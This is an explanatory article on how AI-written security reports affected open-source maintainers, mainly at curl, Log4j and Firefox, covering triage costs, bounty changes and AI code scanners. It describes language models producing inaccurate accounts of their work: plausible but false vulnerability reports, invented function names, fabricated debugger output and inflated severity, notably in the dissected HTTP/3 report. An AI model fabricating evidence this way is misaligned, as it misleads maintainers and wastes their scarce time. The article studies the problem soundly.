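# AI-Written Security Reports Before and After Mozilla's Work with Claude Mythos Preview

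## What a security report is and what it costs to answer

A security report warns the people responsible for a piece of software about a flaw an attacker could use. In May 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, described how AI models had changed the value of such reports. Brian Grinstead, Christian Holler and Frederik Braun wrote in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* that only months earlier, open-source projects (those whose code anyone may read and reuse) had known AI-generated security reports mostly as "unwanted slop" that was plausible but wrong, and easy to produce but slow to answer. Since then, Firefox's developers had fixed hundreds of flaws found by AI models, mostly by Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. In a post with the same title as Mozilla's, the programmer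 Simon Willison (2026) copied out the figures behind Mozilla's chart of security fixes from all sources, which ranged from 17 to 31 a month through 2025 and reached 423 in April 2026.

Mozilla said the change came about because the models had become more capable and its own engineers had become much better at steering them and filtering out the noise. But Firefox is an unusual case. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla was mostly describing bugs that its own staff had gone looking for. A typical open-source maintainer, meaning someone who decides what a project fixes and releases, gets reports from strangers and has a few spare evenings to read them. To judge what exactly changed and how far the change reaches beyond Firefox, we need to know what maintainers have to do when a report arrives.

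### From arrival to published fix

The curl project is a useful example because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about nearly everything that happens there. curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, and it is built into phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the project's procedure as of September 2025. At that time, the project was receiving three or four reports a week and had received nearly 600 in six years.

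A reporter filed the suspected vulnerability on HackerOne, a platform that handles security reports for software makers. Only the reporter and curl's security team of seven long-serving maintainers could see it. Someone on the team replied within an hour on average. Several members then worked out whether the claim was true, which took hours to days. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved reports of real bugs with no security consequences to the public bug tracker. If a report seemed to have merit, they questioned the reporter and ran any code the reporter had supplied to trigger the bug, known as a test case or reproducer.

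A small fraction of reports passed review. For each one, the team and the reporter worked out what triggers the flaw and what harm it can do, agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and drafted a patch, the code change that removes the flaw. Stenberg notes that drafting the patch also helps the team check that it has understood the problem. The team put fixes for low and medium flaws straight into the public code without mentioning security, so that any problems with them could surface before the next release, which was at most eight weeks away. It held back fixes for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before a release, to shorten the time in which someone could work out the attack from the fix.

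The team then wrote a security advisory, which explains the mistake, the harm it can cause, the affected versions, and the exact code changes that introduced and fixed it. The flaw also needs a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which curl has the authority to issue itself. About a week before the release, the team warned the distributors of open-source operating systems. On release day it published everything, including the original exchange with the reporter, who could then claim a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders for valid reports. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that curl's bounty had brought in 81 genuine security problems since 2019 for just over $90,000.

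The curl project has since dropped parts of this procedure. It now pays no rewards, and since late October 2026 it has asked reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity publicly from the start.

One report to curl in September 2026 went through every stage, from submission to a released fix. Luna Tong of Anthropic sent it on the 15th, after finding the flaw with an Anthropic code-scanning service for open-source projects. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, a rating it had given only two published flaws since 2021. The team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced the CVE number but withheld all details. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

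A real bug can keep taking up maintainers' time after it is fixed. In December 2025 somebody reported that curl could wrongly accept a website's certificate if the user typed an address beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The maintainers fixed the bug on 8 December and decided that the circumstances were too far-fetched for a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the body that settles CVE disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before siding with curl on 24 June 2026, more than six months after the fix. In his post *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg explains that he resisted because each new CVE sends security teams all over the world off to patch and update, work that curl itself never sees.

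Triage means checking whether a report is true, new and serious before anyone fixes anything. Seriousness can be the hardest of these to judge. curl keeps a long list of things it does not normally count as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks, crashes that a malicious server can cause but that lead to nothing worse, and problems that arise only when a programmer uses the library in ways the documentation rules out. An outsider or a model can describe one of these accurately and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability.

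### Memory errors, and the tools that catch them

Many of the flaws in the Firefox and curl reports are errors in handling memory. A program written in C or C++ reserves a block of memory, uses it, and then "frees" it for reuse. In a use-after-free, the program keeps using the address of a block it has already freed, which may now hold other data. If an attacker can choose that data, the program acts on it. An out-of-bounds access is reading or writing beyond the end of a block.

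The flaw that Tong reported was a use-after-free. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) explains how it could be exploited. A victim uploads a file to a malicious server. The server pauses the upload and then cancels it in a way that leaves curl with the address of a block of memory it is about to free. While shutting down, curl downloads more data from the server into that memory, then reads the address of the next code to run from it. The server supplied that address, so the attacker chooses which code runs. Stenberg doubts that this would often work in practice, and a crash is more likely. The upload has to be around 135 kilobytes, memory has to be laid out in a particular way, and the attacker has roughly 23 bytes to work with.

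Errors like these can cause no visible symptoms, so developers use sanitizers, tools that stop a program when it misuses memory. The best known, AddressSanitizer, comes with the Clang compiler and adds checks to a program as the compiler builds it. Clang's manual *AddressSanitizer* gives a four-line example of a program that reserves memory for 100 numbers, frees it, and then reads one of the numbers. With the sanitizer on, the program stops at the bad read and prints the line where it happened, along with the lines that reserved and freed the memory. The program runs at about half its normal speed, but according to Clang, the tool gives no false alarms.

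Because of that reliability, a maintainer who receives a test case that trips a sanitizer can run it and know within minutes that the memory error exists. A person still has to judge how much the error matters. In June 2026, for example, curl published an advisory, *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF*, for a flaw that a sanitizer detects but that arises only in applications using an extremely rare option. Many other vulnerabilities, such as the certificate bug with the leading dot, involve no memory error, so AddressSanitizer would not detect them.

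Fuzzing, an older way of finding bugs in bulk, made work for maintainers well before language models did. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs, often with a sanitizer switched on, to see whether any of them break it. The computer scientist John Regehr points out in *Responsible and Effective Bugfinding* that fuzzers keep rediscovering known bugs. He thinks perfect automatic sorting is probably impossible, because people decide what counts as a "distinct" bug. Still, when a fuzzer crashes a program, anyone can rerun the input that caused the crash, whereas a language model asked for a vulnerability can describe one that doesn't exist.

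Browsers run code from untrusted websites, so Firefox divides itself into separate processes. Content processes load the web pages. By default each site gets its own content process, according to Mozilla's *Process Model*, and each runs in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that blocks access to most of the computer. The parent process has no sandbox and can reach files, devices and the network. When a content process needs one of these, it must send a request to the parent. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* calls the parent's checks on those requests a critical part of the design. An attacker who exploits a use-after-free in a content process is therefore usually still confined to the sandbox. To get out, the attacker needs a second flaw, called a sandbox escape, that causes the parent to carry out an action it should reject.

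### Slop, and the arithmetic of answering it

Slop is AI-generated material that looks competent but is wrong or empty. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) cites earlier research that found slop has a veneer of quality, takes far less effort to make than the same thing would without AI, and is easy to mass-produce. The term is a judgment of quality, so not every AI-written report is slop. In an October 2026 post titled *"ignore the slop"*, Stenberg wrote that he does not apply the term to the AI-written reports curl now receives, because they are typically correct, even if much too wordy.

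Prompting a model for a slop report takes seconds, but answering the report can take hours. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each, which comes to between one and a half and twelve hours of work per report. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, so they took the team at least twelve hours, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for all their work on curl.

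Refuting a false claim is slow partly because there may be nothing to run. The maintainer has to follow the alleged path through the code until it turns out to be impossible, then check that no other path leads to the same place. Stenberg writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that a reporter who leaves out the reproducer leaves the project to make one. Maintainers also can no longer judge a report by how well it is written. According to the survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), well-written reports used to go with careful analysis, but now anybody can produce the right headings and a convincing error log. The survey also describes a worse case, in which a model repackages an old flaw that developers fixed without announcing it. There may then be no public record to contradict the claim that the flaw is new.

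Length makes all of this worse. In a February 2026 newsletter post, *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*, Seth Larson complains that reports as long as blog posts take longer to judge than they should, whether or not they are genuine.

Very little of this burden falls on the sender. HackerOne lowers the reputation of users whose reports a project rejects, but a new user can open another account. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* describes the result as a tragedy of the commons, in which each contributor gains from using up reviewers' shared time. That description fits people who are after bounties, but it fits less well for the many reporters who, in Stenberg's view, sincerely believe they are helping. He warned in 2025 that removing the bounties might not stop those reporters.

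The confirmed rate is the share of incoming reports that a project accepts as real vulnerabilities.

Triage hours per real finding = hours per report ÷ confirmed rate

Total load = number of reports × hours per report

Suppose each report takes two hours to check. If 5% of reports are confirmed, the project spends 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 hours on triage for every real vulnerability. If 16% are confirmed, it spends 12.5 hours. But if the better reports also come in greater numbers, total triage time rises, because each report still takes two hours to check. All these figures are illustrative.

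| | Mostly slop | Better reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per month | 20 | 50 |
| Hours per report | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmed rate | 5% | 16% |
| Real findings per month | 1 | 8 |
| Triage hours per real finding | 40 | 12.5 |
| Total triage hours per month | 40 | 100 |

Each real finding now takes maintainers less than a third as much time, but they are working two and a half times as many hours in total. To get back to 40 hours a month, they would have to handle each report in 48 minutes. Good reproducers might make that possible, though long-winded reports make it harder.

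The table also leaves out the work after triage. False reports are rejected at that point, but true ones still need a patch, an advisory and a CVE. If this work takes another ten hours per finding, the monthly totals become 50 hours and 180 hours. The confirmed rate also counts reports of ordinary bugs as failures, the same as reports of bugs that do not exist, even though the project may be glad to fix the ordinary ones.

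*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) proposes a different measure for open-source projects, the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. On the illustrative figures, that improves from one fix per 50 hours to one per 22.5. This is a fair measure of whether the reports are worth having, but it doesn't show whether seven people have 180 hours to give. That had become a practical question for curl by late May 2026, when more than one report a day was coming in, by the count in Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Mozilla could decide how many bugs to look for and how many engineers to assign to fixing them, whereas curl's handful of maintainers have to deal with however many reports strangers send.

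## 2024 to January 2026: reports that looked right and were wrong

Curl had always received some bad reports, but until late 2023 they took the team little effort to handle. The bounty attracted people who searched the code for suspicious patterns, or ran a simple scanner over it, and submitted whatever they found, hoping for a few dollars. The team could spot such reports at once, as Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post of 2 January 2024. By then curl had received 415 reports through the bounty and confirmed 64 of them, about 15%, as vulnerabilities. Another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs.

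The post describes two reports of a newer kind. In autumn 2023, the day before curl was due to publish a severe flaw, a user claimed that the code changes for it had already leaked. The user mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which had mixed up details of older flaws. The team closed that report quickly. The second arrived on the morning of 28 December and described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, in curl's code for two-way web connections. The sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne, wrote proper English and attached a fix. Stenberg spent nineteen minutes reading the code three times without finding the overflow, then asked where it was. The overflow did not exist, and he closed the report that afternoon after several rounds of questions and invented answers.

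Stenberg could not be sure that a language model had written those answers, though they showed several signs of it. He concluded that a bad report does more damage the better it looks, because someone has to research it before rejecting it. He also expected AI tools to find real flaws one day, and to do much better if a person checked their output before sending it.

Eleven months later Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation, named the problem in *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024). He blamed language models, spurious results from scanning tools and reporters who did not think critically. He was seeing reports to several projects at once. Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024) lists CPython (the standard version of Python), the package installer pip, and the web libraries urllib3 and Requests. ITPro's *AI 'slop security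 reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quotes him as writing that the reports look potentially legitimate at first glance "and thus require time to refute". He advised maintainers to treat them as if they were malicious. He told IT Brew for *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025) that he doubted many feasible technical fixes would work at scale. Projects handle security reports in private, so a maintainer who received a strange one could not easily learn that others were getting them too.

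### A fake exploit, line by line

In talks in February and October 2026, Stenberg used the same slop report as his example. A HackerOne user, evilginx, sent the report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, to curl on 4 May 2025. HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, and it runs many streams of data over one connection. According to evilginx, a malicious server could make stream 3 depend on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3, and the loop would corrupt curl's memory and perhaps let the attacker run code. The idea was plausible, since the use-after-free that curl disclosed in June 2026 was in its handling of stream dependencies in HTTP/2, the previous version.

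The instructions for reproducing the attack begin with a patch for aioquic, a Python library that can act as an HTTP/3 server. The version-control program Git labels a patch with identifiers calculated from the file's contents, but the ones in this patch, 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a, look typed by hand. The patch's header lists the number of new lines as nine, but only five follow, and Git rejects patches whose line counts don't match. Anyone who followed the instructions would probably have got stuck here, before testing curl.

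The report then gives the code of the malicious server. According to a comment, the server opens 100 streams, but the loop below the comment opens 50. The server sends the letter A 65,535 times on each stream. Real exploits often do something similar because the letter A has the code 41 in hexadecimal. If a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, fills with 41s, the attacker's data has reached a place it should never reach.

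The proof of the crash is supposed to come from GDB, a debugger that lets a programmer pause a running program and inspect it. The user tells GDB to pause at a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame. No such function exists, though the name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3. GDB always prints a line after this kind of command, either confirming the stopping point or warning that it can't find the function, and the report shows neither. The next thing it shows is the program crashing inside the nonexistent function, at a sixteen-digit address. This passage is headed "Expected Output", so evilginx did not quite claim to have seen the output.

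After that, one register contains only 41s, as expected. A section on memory corruption contains the claim that "analysis shows" an overwritten return address, but no output from the analysis. The report ends with a rule for detecting the attack on a network and advice on fixing HTTP/3 software.

*Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026) lists what was wrong on a slide headed "LIES": the function does not exist, the debugger session and register contents are made up, and the crash does not happen. The team closed the report as not applicable. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an article about the talk on the free software news site LWN, quotes Stenberg as admitting that he "wasted far too much time" on the report because he was less experienced with slop then. Searching for the function's name would have quickly exposed the fake, but a maintainer would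 start there only if he already suspected it was invented, and people who lied about vulnerabilities had not usually faked a debugger session.

### Why good writing slowed maintainers down

Language models let people produce well-written reports without careful work, so maintainers could no longer sort reports quickly by the quality of the writing. Stenberg told his audience that a user could even ask the model to make the problem sound "really horrible".

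Stenberg learned new signs that AI had written a report. The AI-written reports were too polite, whereas people who find a bug themselves tend to be a bit annoyed when they write in. Their English was perfect, their titles had capital letters on every word, and they were far too long and full of bullet points. But these signs only help to show who wrote the text, and a maintainer needs to know whether the flaw exists. Many reporters are not fluent in English, and Stenberg had written in 2024 that he saw nothing wrong with using AI to translate a genuine finding. If curl rejected every report that read as if a chatbot had written it, it would eventually reject a real vulnerability.

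A more useful sign appeared once a maintainer asked a question. The replies were apologetic and too long, and they drifted to other problems, because the sender was copying messages to and from a chatbot. heise online's *To the point of burnout* describes a similar exchange in which the sender's answers became inconsistent as soon as somebody pointed out errors. By that stage, the maintainer had already read the report and the code.

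A test case did not prove that a report was real either. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, said that two of that week's slop reports included test code that didn't use curl. The team also received several detailed and accurate reports that week, so it could not ignore its inbox, even temporarily.

Some false reports describe the code accurately. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, the developer defnull gives the example of a warning that an attacker who has stolen a website's secret signing key can forge cookies and run code on the server. Even if that is true, the flaw is whatever let the attacker steal the key. In another example, the reporter made an internal function fail by calling it directly, which skipped the checks that normally protect it. Such a demonstration runs as the reporter says it will. To reject it, a maintainer has to work out what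 an attacker could reach in a real program, which requires knowledge of the whole design.

### How much of the decline was AI?

In the first half of 2025, curl's seven-member security team received about two reports a week. By early July, it had accepted about 5% of them as vulnerabilities, compared with 15% up to the start of 2024. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that Stenberg estimated the rate for all of 2025 at below 5%.

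The figures in *Death by a thousand slops* don't support blaming AI slop for the whole fall in the confirmed rate. Stenberg classed about 20% of the 2025 submissions as AI slop. At two reports a week, there were roughly 53 by early July, of which about 11 were AI slop, about 3 were real vulnerabilities, and nearly 40 were neither. Without the AI slop, the confirmed rate would still have been only about 6%.

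Real findings had also become scarcer. The bounty's total of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 64 at the start of 2024 to 81 in July 2025. About 3 of those 17 came in 2025, which leaves about 14 for 2024, or 7 per half-year. If people had kept finding real flaws at that pace, about 13% of the reports in early 2025 would have been genuine. The numbers are small, so the drop from 7 to 3 could be chance.

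The 20% figure may well be too low, because Stenberg was also seeing more of what he called human slop and often suspected AI behind it. In February 2026 he put AI slop at 30 to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess. At 70%, AI would explain almost all of the fall in the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities, since 3 among the remaining 16 reports is close to the old rate, but at 30% it would explain rather little. The distinction matters less to the maintainers, because a false report takes just as long to answer whoever wrote it.

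### How typical was curl?

Most of what the public knows about this period comes from a few maintainers who like to write, especially Stenberg. Outsiders can't count private reports, so the best way to check their accounts is to see whether other projects published figures.

Log4j, a library that Java programs use to keep logs, joined a bounty programme on the platform YesWeHack in 2024, with reward money from the Sovereign Tech Fund (Apache Log4j, *Log4j participates in the bug bounty program*, 2024). The programme was quiet for more than a year, but in December 2025 reports started to arrive in large numbers. The maintainer ppkarwasz wrote in *Addressing AI-slop in security reports* that they amounted to a denial-of-service attack. Over the next three months Log4j received 50 security reports and only about 20 ordinary bug reports. ppkarwasz thought that perhaps one security report in twenty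 described even a minor real problem.

| Project and period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| curl, 2019 to start of 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) |
| curl, January to early July 2025 | about 2 a week | about 5% |
| Log4j, July 2024 to November 2025 | 32 (about 2 a month) | 3 (9%) |
| Log4j, December 2025 to February 2026 | 50 (about 17 a month) | perhaps 5%, counting minor issues |

Log4j ended up with about the same share of real findings as curl, but its flood of reports began later. The companies that run bounty programmes also saw the flood arrive at different times. In TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*, Michiel Prins of HackerOne reported a rise in plausible false positives from language models. Casey Ellis, the founder of its competitor Bugcrowd, said his company was getting 500 more submissions a week but had not seen a significant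 spike in slop. In early 2026, Bugcrowd's queue grew by 334% in three weeks, almost entirely because of low-quality reports, according to its *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*. Bugcrowd sells report checking, so it has an interest in describing that work as hard, but its later account is easier to believe because it had earlier reported no significant spike.

Money may have drawn the slop to curl and Log4j, which both paid for vulnerabilities, but someone in the audience at Stenberg's talk in February 2026 said that reports to their project had risen by 600% even though it had never offered a bounty. The person gave no starting figure, so the increase could be from one report to seven. The web framework Django was also getting slop, and Socket's *Django joins curl in pushing back on AI slop security reports* describes reports that cite fake commits and code that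 doesn't exist. In the same month, a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation started writing shared guidance for maintainers, according to Johansson's mailing list post *AI-slop and how it affects Open Source* (2026).

The Linux kernel is the clearest exception. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its senior maintainers, as saying the slop was "kind of funny" and "didn't really worry us". The whole reason may be that Linux has far more people than curl to share the work.

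The broadest study looks at open-source contributions in general. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) first reviewed what developers were saying in 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 threads on a mailing list for open-source mentors. Developers complained about the volume of contributions, burnout and projects shutting out newcomers. The researchers then analyzed more than two million issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from 294 widely used projects. They used a statistical model to project from each project's past what 2025 would have looked like without a change, then compared the projection with what happened. Projects received more pull requests than projected and accepted a smaller share of them. For one-time contributors, the acceptance rate was 18% below the projection.

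This is good evidence that maintainers of many projects had more poor work to read in 2025. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the model's estimate of AI's effect would include the effects of anything else that changed that year. The data also doesn't cover security reports, so Afroz and colleagues rely on the blog posts for those. One post they quote describes seven reports in 16 hours at a project whose name they removed. The same thing happened at curl in January 2026, so the unnamed project is almost certainly curl again.

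### Questions, bans and public ridicule

Two days after the fake HTTP/3 report, Willison reposted an angry announcement by Stenberg. From then on, everyone who sent curl a security report had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the text. Anyone who said yes could expect further questions meant to check that a thinking person was involved. The team would also instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Stenberg added that curl had yet to receive a valid report made with the help of AI. According to heise online's *cURL maintainer*, he was reacting to a report about a function that curl doesn't have, which fits the HTTP/3 report.

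The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to using AI. This was predictable, because admitting it led to an interrogation and the team had no way to disprove a denial.

Bans did little because a banned user could open a new account the next day. HackerOne's reputation scores have the same weakness, and they would not have stopped the sender of the imaginary buffer overflow in 2023, whose score was decent. Relying on them more heavily would also disadvantage newcomers. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of very similar HackerOne reports where reviewers had accepted one and rejected the other, and found that the accepted report tended to come from the reporter with the higher reputation.

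Stenberg also tried public shaming. He kept a list of slop reports on his website, which had 21 entries by July 2025. By January 2026, curl was warning reporters that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time, a warning Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Stenberg said this helped to some degree, but the reports kept coming. Public shaming is a weak deterrent for people who use throwaway accounts, or who sincerely trust the chatbot and so don't expect to be listed.

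People often suggested charging reporters a fee and refunding it for good reports. Stenberg thought a fee would probably slow the slop down a lot. But he found the idea hostile for a project where anybody should be able to report a problem, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money. One reader of his 2024 post, who used curl at work, pointed out that their employer would not be able to pay.

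Another idea is to have a language model read the reports first. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 9,942 reports that HackerOne had made public. Projects had accepted 8,542 of these and rejected 1,400. The researchers asked GPT-5 to act as an expert reviewer and sort a test set of 1,989 reports into valid and invalid. It was right 82% of the time, whereas accepting every report would have been right 86% of the time. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports, and about two-thirds of the reports it rejected were valid. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, caught 44% of the invalid reports. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on past decisions, caught 43% and made fewer mistakes overall.

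If GPT-5 had screened 100 reports to curl, 5 of them real, and made errors at the same rates, the team would still have had to read about 69 false reports, and GPT-5 would have had a fair chance of rejecting a real one. This estimate is rough because most public HackerOne reports are valid, while most of curl's were not, and the study didn't separate AI-written reports from the rest.

The study also helps explain why the models did badly. The researchers sorted the reasons for rejecting one common type of report, and many had little to do with whether the reporter was telling the truth: the behaviour was intentional, the fault was in somebody else's software, the file was meant to be public, or the impact was too small to matter. A model can't determine these things from the report alone. When the researchers supplied examples of what reviewers reject and why, the models caught more of the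 invalid reports.

At Log4j, ppkarwasz gave up on stopping the reports and proposed limiting the time spent on them. Maintainers would quickly sort them into serious and questionable, and the questionable ones could wait for weeks or months. He would spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on them. But a clumsy report of a real flaw could be sorted as questionable and left waiting. Afroz and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they interviewed 11 maintainers about their remedies and surveyed 229 open-source practitioners. Communities preferred defences that take little effort, which protect reviewers but can keep out the newcomers a project needs.

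### curl stops paying

By January 2026, ending bounty payments was one of the few remedies curl had not tried. It had paid from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg believed the top prize led so many reporters to call their findings critical. That month, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* recounts that some of them described real bugs and took a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability. Curl had already received twenty reports that year.

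*The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) gave formal notice on curl's mailing list on 26 January, and curl paid nothing for reports from 1 February. According to the project's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the bounty created "too strong incentives" to look for problems and to invent them where there were none. Stenberg had recognized the previous summer that ending the bounty would remove a reason for skilled professional bug hunters to look at curl. On 4 February he wrote that, based on the early data, ending it "may not make much difference".

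At the same time, curl had left HackerOne and begun taking reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that this was a mistake, and on 1 March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. By late April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos*, slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed was back at 15 to 16%. But AI models had become much better at finding real flaws in those same months, so it is hard to tell how much ending the bounty contributed to the improvement.

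## 2024 to February 2026: failed code audits, then the first AI findings that held up

Mozilla tried language models on its own code well before outsiders sent it good AI findings. Its engineers asked models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities in parts of Firefox where a mistake would be dangerous. The models read the code without running it. Mozilla saw some promise in the results, but it did not extend the audits to more of the browser because too many of the reported flaws turned out not to be real. It gave no figure for this false positive rate.

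### Why reading alone misleads

Whether a line of code is dangerous usually depends on other code. A function that copies data into a block of memory without checking that it fits looks like a buffer overflow, but there is no flaw if all the code that calls it has already checked the length. A model given only the function can't check whether that code does so.

In *Hacking with AI SASTs*, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reviews several commercial AI scanners he tried in 2025. (SAST stands for static application security testing, or looking for flaws in code without running it.) He lists the kinds of findings a scanner has to discard: flaws that a check elsewhere prevents, flaws in code that can never run, flaws in test files, and flaws the scanner made up. ZeroPath, the scanner he liked best, often made mistakes about macros, which are short names that a C compiler replaces with longer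 pieces of code. Rogers also scanned Squid, a proxy whose purpose is to fetch web pages for its users, and got a warning that an attacker could make it fetch web pages.

Comments can mislead a scanner too. A comment in curl described one of a function's arguments as optional. An AI scanner correctly reported that curl would crash if a caller left it out, but the argument had always been required, so the maintainers corrected the comment.

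Errors like these matter more in mature code, where real vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a model finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. Fewer than 5% of its roughly 210 warnings are right. A model that judges 98% of functions correctly can therefore still give engineers a list about as bad as curl's bounty inbox in 2025. To use such a list, they need a quick way to discard the false warnings. Mozilla got one in 2026 by having the model run test cases, but by then other people had already got useful results from models that only read the code.

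### Good findings in the middle of the slop

In May 2025, Stenberg complained that curl had never received a valid report made with AI. On 11 August, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, reported a real vulnerability in curl. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg (2025) calls this the first report to curl in which someone seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately, although he didn't know how much of the work people had done.

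In mid-September, Rogers reported a memory error in the code that let curl use Kerberos, a login system, with the old file transfer protocol FTP. The error was real, but the surrounding code had been broken for about a year and a half, so no attacker could reach it. curl's maintainers deleted the feature, almost 1,000 lines of code. On 23 September, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company with its own AI code analyser, reported another real vulnerability.

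Rogers had been sending other bugs, in unrelated parts of curl, and Stenberg asked how he was finding them. Rogers was using a set of AI tools, mostly ZeroPath. As Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, Rogers then handed over everything the tools had produced. The first list had more than 200 suspected problems, even though curl already ran five conventional code analysers and a fuzzing service, and fixed everything they reported. The list led to about 50 fixes.

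From the outside, Rogers inferred roughly how the scanners work. They index the code and try to work out the program's purpose. Then they pick out suspicious places, often using a conventional search tool set to flag far too much, and have a language model trace whether an attacker's data could reach them. The last stage filters out false positives and duplicates and assigns severities. Rogers found the severities so unreliable that he ignored them.

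Rogers's *Retrospective* compares conventional analysers to spell-checkers and these scanners to grammar checkers, because the scanners take context into account. One finding was in curl's handling of TFTP, a very simple file transfer protocol. The specification requires the client to accept data only from the port the server chose at the start, but curl accepted data from any port, so somebody on the same network could insert their own data into the transfer. Another finding was that curl could leave an incomplete file on the server without reporting an error when it resumed an interrupted upload over an encrypted connection.

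The AI scanners also covered code that curl's other analysers did not. A conventional analyser needs a working build of the program, and curl can be built for a very large number of combinations of systems and libraries. The AI scanners did not need a build, which Stenberg thought was a main reason they found so much.

More lists followed, and by 17 October the team had gone through 809 issues from ZeroPath and AISLE. About 15% were confirmed problems that curl had fixed, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. In its good years the bounty programme had also confirmed about 15% of reports, but those were vulnerabilities, while most of the problems fixed here were small bugs. Stenberg was still delighted. Rogers reports that, by Stenberg's count, only about 20% of ZeroPath's issues were false. If that held for all 809, roughly 160 were false, 120 led to fixes,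 and more than 500 were neither false nor fixed. Some of those were probably duplicates, which ZeroPath often produced, and others were accurate observations about things too minor to change.

The issues were also quick to check. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing did most of the work on the first list within a couple of days, so they can't have spent much more than a quarter of an hour on each issue, whereas an ordinary report took the team hours. A scanner's entry named the file, quoted the code and gave the reason in a few lines. Nobody was waiting for a payment or arguing that the bug was critical.

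The slop continued in the meantime. In one week of December 2025, curl received six security reports. Two were clearly AI slop, and one described a real vulnerability. That brought the number of vulnerabilities awaiting publication to three, all found by people using AI tools, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. His *A curl 2025 review* reports both an explosion of AI slop and several hundred bug fixes from AI analysers.

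His later estimates of the fixes were lower. In his February 2026 talk, he mentioned more than 100 bugs. In May, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* put the total at 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, mainly thanks to AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, with probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities among them. The May figure is the most useful of the three because it is tied to a stated period and named tools, but it is still a recollection.

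By then curl was running scans itself. In March 2026 Stenberg ran one AI analyser at its maximum setting and got almost 100 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*, guessed that 80 to 90% were accurate. The 15% from October is the share of issues that were fixed, so comparing it with this estimate doesn't show how much the tools improved. If 20% of those earlier issues were false, then about 80% were accurate even then.

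### What the good reporters did differently

Their tools were inexpensive. Rogers used free trials, and told Bressers (2025), who hosts a podcast on open-source security, that a subscription covering 25 projects cost around $200 a month. The tools were hard to find, because Google searches returned mostly blog posts, academic papers and old products with "AI" added to the name.

Rogers used his about 15 years of experience in security to review each finding and the tool's proposed fix before sending anything. If he couldn't follow a description, he asked ChatGPT to explain it, and for some findings he also had it write code to demonstrate the flaw. He reworked every patch to match the project's style. When he couldn't tell whether an attacker could use a bug, he filed it as an ordinary bug and said so. Public shaming had done little to stop careless reporters, but Stenberg's public list of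 slop made Rogers hesitate. He told Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?* that even with the bug in front of him, he worried about ending up on the list.

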